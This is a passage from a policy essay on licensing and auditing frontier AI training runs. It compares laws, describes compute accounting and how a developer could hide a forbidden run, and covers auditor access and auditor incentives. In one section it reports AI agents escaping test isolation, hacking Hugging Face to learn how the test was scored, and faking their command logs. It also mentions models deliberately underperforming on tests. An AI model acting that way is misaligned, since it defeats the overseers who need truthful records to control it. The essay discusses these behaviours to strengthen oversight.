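| New York, RAISE Act | No outside auditor required; a state office oversees developers | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Partly, as in Illinois |
| European Union, AI Act | Commission staff or experts the Commission appoints | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's courts | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Partly: notification and risk management, but no express power to stop a run |

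The Illinois law passed the state's House by 110 to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). It applies in full to developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe each deviation and recommend improvements (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

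An annual audit is a reasonable way to check a company's habits, but a licence for a 90-day training run needs an inspector who is present during the run. Suppose a developer trains a model from February to April 2028, and in March its engineers leave a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, contrary to the company's published framework. Nobody steals it, so there is no incident to report. The auditor arrives in November, finds the lapse in the security logs and delivers a report in December. The attorney general reads it in January 2029 and can then sue, ten months after the lapse. The model has probably been on sale for most of that time.

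The audit may also be limited to the act's section on safety frameworks. Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the developer's obligations under the act, but the wording that DLA Piper (2026) quotes limits it to that section. Under that wording, an auditor need not check whether the developer reported its incidents within 72 hours. This would be a serious gap, because outsiders rarely learn of an incident that a developer does not report.

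Private parties cannot fill such gaps by suing. The Illinois and New York laws expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations, and California's reserves civil penalties to the attorney general, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. As a small exception, employees in California can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 took different approaches to private inspection. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection in injury lawsuits. The private bodies would decide whether a model was safe enough, and the state could withdraw its approval from a body that did the job badly. AB 1405 dealt only with AI auditors. It would create a public register of them and a way for people to report their misconduct, but it would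 not require developers to hire one.

SB 813 comes close to making private judgment final, and lawsuits are slow. The Dispatch objects that private AI governance mostly takes effect after deployment, when victims are already suing, and cites the rating agencies that rated very risky loans highly before the 2008 crash. Neither bill would have placed any condition on a training run.

The European system resembles a licence more closely. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The experts may get access to the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

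The experts in this arrangement work for the Commission, whereas the auditor in Illinois works for the company under inspection. The Commission can also act without an expert's agreement, unlike the agency with limited discretion in Anthropic's plan. The arrangement's weakness is timing, because the Commission's strongest measures concern the European market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which may be well before training ends, and the Commission's guidelines treat training as part of the model's life. But a company could finish a run and keep the model for internal use in another country, and the Commission would then have no model on the European market to recall.

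### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

Several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. It has private inspectors and no public judge. Common Dreams reports that critics called the accord "as dangerous as it is absurd".

From 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ran a similar voluntary programme for the five largest American investment banks. The banks agreed to let the SEC supervise their whole groups, but could withdraw. By late September 2008 Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bear Stearns had collapsed and been forced into a sale, and Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme that month and said it was clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". The accord has weaker enforcement than that programme, which had a public supervisor with its own inspectors.

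In Congress, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte originally sponsored the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) together. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, so a stricter audit rule in Illinois could survive. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Those audits would examine work inside a company before any release, which is closer to overseeing training than anything in the state laws. None of the reported changes would require developers to get permission to train.

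Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Overcoming a filibuster takes 60 senators, and overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Any federal regime in the next two years therefore needs substantial Republican support or the president's consent. President Trump has so far preferred voluntary arrangements.

### Can an agency hire the experts?

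The main practical objection is that an agency would lack the staff, pay and speed to keep up with AI developers. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that even Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the industry to write the rules (Common Dreams, *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech*). Representative Ted Lieu replied that by this reasoning Congress could never oversee medicine, energy or aeroplanes. A legislature can delegate such work to an expert agency, but the agency still needs experts. In the Los Angeles Times essay *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), a member of an INPO advisory board warns that review by people who do not know what to look for can be worse than no review.

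Thomas doubts that Congress would give an agency the money and hiring freedom it needs, and considers this a reason to prefer an SRO. Precedent contradicts his doubt about money, because some agencies are already funded by the companies they regulate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget this way, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is funded by charges to the national banks it supervises. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois's AI law also lets the state charge large developers for the cost of administering it.

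Congress has also relaxed the rules on pay. The Comptroller's office has its own salary scale, and the SEC has been able to pay above normal federal rates since 2002. OpenAI wants CAISI to have temporary posts for engineers from industry and hiring powers like those of CHIPS for America, the Commerce Department programme that subsidises chip factories. But none of these agencies offers an engineer close to the $1 million a year that Thomas has in mind. The clearest federal exception is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity company whose chief executive has earned several million dollars a year. Its salaries are easier to defend than a regulator's because it funds itself by selling power, but President Trump still attacked them in 2020.

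Thomas is probably right about salaries, but an agency may not need to match the industry's. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and some other researchers will presumably take a pay cut for work they consider important. Private inspection also closes much of the pay gap, because auditing firms can pay market rates and aren't bound by federal salary scales. The European Commission already uses this approach, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in assessing the risks of advanced models.

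The levy would be small for the companies involved. If an AI agency paid for 200 specialists, both staff and contractors, at an average of $500,000 a year each, the total would be $100 million a year, or $10 million for each of ten developers. Renting 96,000 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour costs about $415 million, so the levy would add about 2.4% to the chip rental for one training run the size of the hypothetical run. The agency would still need enough skilled staff of its own to recognise a poor audit, as the FAA needed its own inspectors at Boeing.

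More funding can also speed up reviews. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for meeting review deadlines. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) later found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems than those approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data, but the finding is a reason to worry about OpenAI's proposed time limit, which would put even more pressure on reviewers because missing the deadline would trigger automatic release.

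Fourteen months would be far too slow for a training licence. An AI agency would have to decide within days whether a run could continue past a checkpoint, so its inspectors would need to know the system beforehand. Bank supervisors keep examiners inside the largest banks all year for much the same reason. An AI agency could do the same because it would have only a dozen or so developers to supervise.

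Keeping such an agency working may be the harder problem. Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve so that it would not depend on annual budgets. In 2025 the Trump administration nevertheless ordered it to stop most of its work and tried to dismiss most of its staff, and Congress cut the limit on its funding by almost half. An AI agency with very well-paid staff and a secure levy could likewise stop enforcing its licences after an election. If the statute also required developers to pay for audits and publish the results, as Illinois does, the auditors could continue their work, and the next government would at least know which breaches the agency had ignored.

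## What an auditor must be able to see

To find out whether a licence holder is training a second, unlicensed model, an auditor would need records of what the company's chips were doing and a way to check those records without relying on the company's word. Reading the company's safety manuals might not reveal the second model, even if the manuals are excellent. Evidence on the other licence conditions comes from other sources, and some of it does not exist until the training run is over.

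### Counting the computation

The first condition of the invented licence caps the run at 3×10^26 FLOP, and an auditor can estimate the total in two ways. The data centres' records give the number of chips, the hours they ran and their useful speed. The holder's training logs give the size of the model and the amount of training data. The most common type of model takes about six operations per weight to train on each fragment of text, so training 1.5 trillion weights on 33 trillion fragments takes 6 × 1.5×10^12 × 3.3×10^13, or about 3×10^26 FLOP. Both sets of records build up during the run, so the auditor can compare the estimates every day. If the data centres' figure is much higher, either the holder has overestimated how efficiently the chips run or the chips have also been used for other work.

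Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate these two possibilities. A verifier has to check that the declared work was what the developer claims, and also that there was no undeclared work. For the undeclared work, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting. Under the licence it would work like this:

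1. The holder keeps a register of every job, with the chips it used, the hours it took and its purpose.
2. The auditor counts the chips at each site, which gives the total number of chip-hours available.
3. The auditor tests a sample of the entries to see whether they are true.
4. The auditor subtracts the verified chip-hours from the total. If too few remain for a forbidden run, the holder passes.

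The auditor must verify enough chip-hours that the remainder could not support a forbidden training run. The 96,000 chips at the two named sites provide about 841 million chip-hours a year. The licensed run uses 207 million of them, and the rest go to serving customers, small experiments and repairs. At 40% utilisation, one chip-hour yields 4×10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44×10^18 FLOP, so a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 69 million chip-hours, or 8.3% of the year's total. If the auditor can verify all but 5% of the chip-hours, the remainder seems too small for such a run.

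But the hidden run might be more efficient than that. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and developers already use 8-bit numbers for some training. At that speed and 50% utilisation, a forbidden run would need 28 million chip-hours, or 3.3% of the total, so it could fit into the 5%. A hidden run is also harder to detect among more chips. A company with a million chips has nearly 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, of which 28 million is 0.3%, and broken and idle chips probably account for more than that. Compute accounting therefore suits two named sites much better than a large company's entire stock of chips.

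### Re-running a sample

The most convincing way to check a register entry is to repeat the work. During the run, the holder saves a snapshot of the weights every hour, along with the code and data it used. It also sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of each file, a short number that changes if the file does, so the auditor can detect later alterations. The auditor then picks some hours at random, repeats each one on a trusted cluster from its starting snapshot, and compares the result with the next snapshot. Small differences are normal because of how chips round numbers, but a large difference suggests that the chips spent the hour on something else.

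The trusted cluster is a small data centre that both sides believe will not leak the holder's secrets. If it had 1,000 chips, it would need 96 hours to repeat one hour of the full run, so in 90 days it could check about 22 of the 2,160 hours. If 5% of the hours were false, the auditor would have a 68% chance of checking at least one of them (1 − 0.95^22). A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would use about a third of the chip-hours in those 90 days, or 13% in the more efficient 8-bit version. If that run used all the chips for whole hours at a time, the auditor would have at least a 95% chance of finding it.

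A holder might instead give the hidden run a share of the chips all the time and claim that the licensed run was inefficient. At 40% utilisation, the licensed run needs 208 million chip-hours. If the holder claimed only 30%, it could account for 278 million, and the extra 69 million would be just enough for the forbidden run. Every entry in the register would refer to a real job. Re-running an hour of the work would show that it needed less time than the holder had claimed, but the holder could reply that 96,000 chips spend more time waiting for one another than 1,000 do, which is often true. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation as an open research problem, along with detecting code and data written to fool a re-run.

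Re-running is less suitable for chips that serve customers, because their work consists of customers' private conversations. The auditor must instead distinguish training from other uses by how the chips behave. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates to the weights, whereas chips serving customers can work in small groups that send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could separate the two if the operator was trying to deceive the auditor, though temporary access to the code would help. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group could serve customers but could not efficiently join a large run. Newer training methods blur the distinction, because a model may spend much of its training generating answers and learning from the good ones. Training spread over many sites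 is also harder to detect than training in one place.

### What works now

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that the amount of computing power, its location and its division between training and other uses can be verified today or in the near future. Scher and Thiergart, however, conclude that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research first. Much of the disagreement arises because Scher and Thiergart expect the cheater to be a rival state with large resources. They add that physical access can often make up for missing technology. A licence holder is a company within the regulator's own territory, so access should be easier to get, provided the law gives auditors a right of entry.

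For a domestic licence, the usable methods are fairly ordinary: counting chips, installing cameras, reading meters and billing records, keeping a job register, fingerprinting snapshots and talking to staff. Whistleblower programmes are also ready, according to Baker and colleagues, though how well they work depends on how many employees know about a breach and how loyal they are. An auditor could probably soon begin re-running small samples on a locked section of the holder's own cluster, but a purpose-built trusted cluster still has to be designed and paid for.

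The more automatic methods are still being researched. They include devices that read the traffic between chips to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared job, sensors that no one can secretly tamper with, and reporting functions built into the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert opinion on hardware for checks between states ranged from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to completely impossible. An agency should not make a licence depend on such devices, although it could require licence holders to help test them.

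### The sites and the weights

Chip counts, delivery records and location checks can show that the right chips are at the two named data centres, and the companies running the sites have most of this evidence from the first day. None of it would reveal a third site, so the auditor should also look at the holder's payments. The 12,000 extra chips in the earlier example of a breach would cost $576,000 a day to rent at $2 per chip-hour, and an accountant could trace those payments through the holder's bank statements during the run. If the holder owned the third site, the auditor would have to look for electricity bills and chip purchases instead.

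The third condition, on protecting the weights, is harder to check. The evidence is lists of who can open or copy the files, logs of who has done so, and the results of break-in attempts commissioned by the holder. The holder has almost all of this evidence, and the cloud company has the rest. The records are available during the run, but they can be incomplete in ways that are hard to notice, because a log covers only the systems that someone has connected to it. If an engineer copies the weights to a forgotten server, the log may not show it. An auditor should therefore try to steal a harmless dummy file, more than once and without warning most of the staff. A failed attempt shows only that the defences stopped that attacker on that day, so it doesn't prove that the weights are secure.

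### Testing the tests

The auditor needs the capability test scores, full records of the model's answers and the snapshot that the holder tested. The holder has all three at every checkpoint, so an auditor who was present could object before training resumed. An annual auditor could repeat the tests on saved snapshots, but too late to halt the run.

The holder's test results could be misleading because it tested an older, weaker snapshot, because its testers did not bring out the model's full capabilities, or because the model deliberately performed badly. Fingerprints can address the first problem, since the tested file's fingerprint should match one in the training register. How well the auditor can address the other two depends on its access to the model.

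In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far each one could see inside a model, how many queries it could make and how large the auditing network was. In the task most like a rigged test, a dishonest developer reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Auditors that saw only the model's final answer did no better than chance, however many queries they made, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of honest and manipulated responses. Access to the model's raw numerical output added 0.08 on average, and access to its internal layers raised the score further.

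The researchers also asked auditors to detect lies by four language models. An auditor with 3,000 examples but no view of the internal layers scored 0.90 on the same scale. One with only 100 examples scored 0.92 if it could see the layer nearest the output, and one with 3,000 examples and that view scored 0.98. Seeing deeper layers usually added little. But when Goyal and colleagues compared a model's average predictions for two groups of people to check whether it treated them equally, extra queries and a larger auditing network helped more than a view of the internals. They conclude that regulators should specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit, because an auditor can sometimes make up for a lack of one with more of another.

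These were simplified audits. The rigged answers came from tiny models built for the experiment, and the auditors learned to detect lies from models that were following instructions to deceive. With the most data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new kinds, and more data often made it worse. Such a lie detector could give an auditor a reason to test a model again, but it should not decide whether a 90-day run continues. The experiment with rigged answers gives a clearer reason for a licence to have the auditor run some tests itself, on a snapshot with the right fingerprint, instead of accepting answers that the holder passes on.

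### The Hugging Face investigation

Evidence about the fifth condition, reporting serious incidents within 72 hours, appears only after something has gone wrong. An auditor can look for it in the holder's security alerts, in logs of what its models did and in the memories of its staff. The auditor cannot prove that every incident was reported, but it can search a sample of the logs for incidents the holder missed and stage a harmless one to test whether the holder's monitoring detects it. It also needs to know what legally counts as an incident. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger California's reporting duty because the state defines a critical safety incident narrowly.

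That attack led to the best recent example of an outside investigation. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them took part in hacking Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in unusual detail what the three could and could not see.

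They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth, and studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. On the first two visits they had only about 285 of these records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a broader search and gave them nearly 1,200, some of which they already had.

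The investigators then tested whether the new set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the record of the agent that had written each one. From this sample, they estimated that they had records for the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. This is a good technique for any auditor, because it measures completeness instead of relying on a promise. Both sets of data still came from OpenAI, which attested that the records were unredacted.

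Even so, there was a lot they could not establish:

- **The model's wider behaviour.** They could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances was also outside the agreed scope.
- **The company's own conduct.** The seven agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its systems were compromised, or whether its planned repairs would be effective.
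- **The integrity of every record.** The agents had learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. At least 7% of the records contained such fakes. All the ones the investigators found were small experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones.
- **The reliability of their own analysis.** There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the attacking agents were copies of the same model. The investigators caught it making mistakes and noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have detected any.

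A licence could remove some of these obstacles by requiring the holder to preserve any model involved in an incident and let investigators run it under security controls. It could also let the agency choose the questions, and investigators could use one developer's model to check another's records. The faked commands are more troubling, because the model under investigation had tampered with the evidence. Logs for a licensed run should therefore go to a system the model cannot reach, with a copy held outside the company.

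More time would also help. METR acknowledges that a full investigation, such as one into whether particular training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A narrower inquiry can establish the basic facts sooner.

### Documents or a desk in the building

The METR investigators had a good deal of access for a short time. A licence would have to specify an auditor's usual level of access, and each higher level lets the auditor see something they would probably miss at the level below.

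| Level of access | What an auditor could check | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the holder has a procedure for each condition | Whether anyone follows the procedures |
| Staff interviews | Whether engineers' accounts match the documents | What the staff do not know or agree to conceal |
| Logs and meters | Computation, sites, and who opened the weights | False entries and systems that keep no log |
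| The model | Whether the holder's test results hold up | How managers used the results |
| Permanent presence | Decisions as managers make them, including whether to halt a run | Projects hidden from most employees |

Google would at first keep auditors near the top of this table. It wants them to work from "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents", such as model cards, which summarise a model's abilities and test results. Google argues that this would make audits more consistent and lower the risk of leaks. With consistent audits, an agency could compare a dozen developers on the same documents, whereas the METR investigators had to negotiate for their data as they went along. But a company that knows exactly which documents the auditor will read can perfect them, and no standard set would include the log of the forgotten server with the weights on it. Google does expect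 later audits to examine the models themselves, once a standards body has agreed what to measure.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised something much closer to the bottom row. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that evaluators from Faculty, the consultancy Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside the company with access "comparable to an employee's". They would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and question staff directly. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said his company would give outsiders similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, Amodei wants every frontier developer to do the same, with the evaluators verifying safety commitments and reporting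 incidents.

For a 90-day run, embedded evaluators are better than Google's annual audit because they would be in the building during the run. But when Anthropic promised them, it conceded that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Employees also differ in what they can see, since a security engineer may have access to logs that a product manager does not. A licence should list the systems that the evaluator can open and let the evaluator report directly to the agency. Otherwise an evaluator might witness a breach and be able to report it only to the company that committed it. An evaluator who stays for years may also grow too friendly with the staff, which is part of the larger problem of who chooses and pays auditors.

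### Keeping the holder's secrets

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving auditors access. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders who could only query a model have extracted its training data or used its answers to train a rival. An auditor with the weights could do much more damage.

The simplest way to protect secrets is to have the auditor work where they are kept, as OpenAI did with METR. Confidential computing, a feature of the most recent chips, can limit what the auditor learns. The auditor and the holder first inspect the test program together. The holder then supplies the weights and the auditor supplies the questions, both encrypted, and the chip releases only the final result, so neither side sees the other's input. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says this can already support some verification, but warns that it is unlikely to withstand every attack by a state.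 The method also suits a fixed test better than an open-ended investigation, in which the auditor must see one answer before choosing the next question.

Auditors and developers also argue over what to publish. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the METR report, and it limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the version they gave the company. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions without an adequate explanation in the text. They said it had not, except where noted. This is a sensible compromise for a public report, but under a licence the agency should always get the full version, because it cannot judge a breach from a paraphrase.

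An auditor may also need classified information, for example to recognise a dangerous answer when testing whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon. Google suggests that the staff of its proposed regulatory body could hold security clearances for this purpose. But American clearances normally go only to citizens, so requiring one for every auditor would exclude many of the best AI researchers. Auditors without clearances could check most of the licence conditions by counting chips, reading meters, re-running samples and trying to break into the servers, leaving only the weapons tests to a smaller cleared team.

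The auditor would need strict limits. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose sensitive information and concentrate power in the hands of whoever collects it, and they would restrict verification to very large uses of computing. A firm that inspected every frontier developer and took away copies of what it saw would be a more attractive target for spies than any of its clients. The auditor should take away only measurements and fingerprints, and leave the weights in the data centre.

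## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditors

Anthropic chose Accenture to supply its embedded evaluators, and from 2028 large developers in Illinois will hire their own auditors. Accenture also has a business group that helps clients adopt Anthropic's Claude models, so it could lose more than an evaluation contract if it fell out with Anthropic. Its evaluators may still be strict, but a licensing system also has to work with less scrupulous auditors, and the usual practice of letting companies choose their own auditors seems to reward leniency.

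### Why an auditor might go easy on a client

The argument has four premises:

1. The company under inspection chooses the auditor and pays the bill.
2. It wants a clean report, because a bad one could stop its training run.
3. If it dislikes the report, it can hire someone else next time.
4. The agency that reads the reports cannot easily tell a lenient one from an honest one.

If all four are true, auditors who report breaches lose business to those who overlook them. This can happen without anyone taking a bribe.

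The usual reply is that auditors depend on their reputations. A clean report is worth buying only if people believe it, so an auditor known for selling clean reports to companies in breach would soon have no customers. Suppose an auditor's reputation is worth $100 million in future work, and reporting a breach would cost it a $5 million contract. The auditor does better to report the breach if the chance of being caught hiding it is above 5%.

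That chance may well be lower for a frontier model, since a badly run capability test can stay hidden unless the model later causes harm. Reputation also matters less when the law requires an audit, because the holder needs a valid report whether or not anyone trusts it. The people who make the decision may also not be the ones with a reputation to lose. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million in 2000 from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year. This was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue and hardly worth the risk to its name, but the partners who ran the Enron account depended on it. Andersen's clients did punish it, as the reputation argument implies, and the firm collapsed in 2002, but by then Enron's investors had lost their money.

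### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and reports to the state's pollution control board.

The board recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no audit firm could inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these apparently strict rules, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples, because plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind.

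Working with the board, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. It ran for two years and had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central pool of research money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
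3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the study, the researchers also took repeat measurements at plants under the old system. For soot and dust, auditors had reported 93% of these plants within the legal limit, including 73% just below it. When the researchers measured again, they found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

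The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore came from how the system hired and checked auditors, not from attracting more honest ones.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in waste water and almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the way the board punished violations, which led owners to clean up where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The board rarely took severe action against a plant slightly over a limit, but it threatened to close plants, or had their power cut off, in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit.

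A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the measured fall in pollution, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. The experiment also can't separate the effects of its four parts, but reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues concede that the people repeating the measurements might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

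### What a dozen developers could copy

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, because an agency can collect a levy from ten companies as easily as from hundreds.

Random assignment is harder. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms to choose from, but only a handful of firms could judge whether an AI model might help someone build a biological weapon, and several of those may already work for a developer. Auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems. When auditors need time to learn, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year. They also note that auditors have a stronger reason to protect their reputations when there are few of them, but that recent American history suggests this is not enough without regulatory oversight.

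Repeat measurements might work better for AI than for factories. A chimney's smoke changes from day to day, so honest readings taken ten days apart can differ. A saved copy of a model's weights, called a checkpoint, stays the same, so a second team can test it weeks later under the same conditions. There would be few developers to sample, but one training run produces many measurements. With six checkpoints and five capability tests at each, the auditor of the invented licence would report 30 results. If it misreported nine, close to the rate of false readings in Gujarat, a second team that repeated six of the 30 at random would have a 91% chance of picking at least one of the nine.

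Paying auditors for accuracy works well for numerical results, such as FLOP totals and test scores, but much less well for opinions. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a company's defences are adequate, and if their pay depended on matching each other, they would both learn to give the conventional answer.

### The breast implants that passed inspection

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Under European law it needed approval from a private certifier, and could choose any that a government had designated. It chose TÜV Rheinland, a German company, which approved its quality system from 1997. TÜV made eight visits in about ten years and announced all of them. It did not test the implants or examine the company's purchase records, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before inspections. French government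 inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then some 300,000 women around the world had the implants.

A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud, but PIP was bankrupt, so many patients sought compensation from TÜV. A court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court disagreed in 2015, France's highest court set that decision aside in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. In 2017, the European Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on signs of a problem. It left the question of compensation to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a patient's claim later that year, then ruled in another case in 2020 that a certifier could in principle owe patients compensation.

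PIP did deceive TÜV, as TÜV has always maintained, but the purchase records would have revealed the industrial silicone, and the rules did not require TÜV to ask for them. Even a fully independent AI auditor could miss a fraud in the same way if it only had to read a standard set of documents. The European Union now requires certifiers to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years, which still seems infrequent.

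### The PCAOB's inspections of company auditors

After Enron, Congress still let American companies choose and pay their financial auditors. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation under the SEC, to inspect and discipline audit firms. The act also stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen had wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

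The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest every three years, re-examining some of their audits. In 46% of the audits it examined in 2023, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. This fell to 39% in 2024. The companies' accounts may still have been correct, and the typical audit is presumably better because the board mostly picks risky ones. But these are poor results after two decades of inspection.

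At the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), puts the odds that random variation explains the latest drop at 1 in 14,000, so either the audits got much better or the inspections changed.

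There is some evidence for each explanation. Inspectors still found deficiencies in about a third of the audits they examined at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, so they were still looking for problems. On the other hand, Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that audit regulators around the world found slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024. The PCAOB's chair also resigned in July 2025, and The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) reports that 84% of the board's enforcement actions that year came before she left.

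The board's budget also fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million for 2026 (Newsfile, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee*, 2026) and will fall again to $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). In August the board planned to close its office for investors (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). Its new chairman wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on each firm's system of quality control. On 2 November the SEC approved amendments to the rule behind that plan (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*).

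Checking an audit firm's procedures is cheaper than redoing its work, and good procedures should prevent many errors. But relying on these checks moves the PCAOB away from repeat measurements like those that exposed Gujarat's auditors, and towards trusting firms to check themselves. An AI agency could make the same shift after a change of government, so a licensing statute should set a minimum number of repeat checks.

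### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) would let companies choose who oversees them, but only from a list that the government controls. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the overseers' customers.

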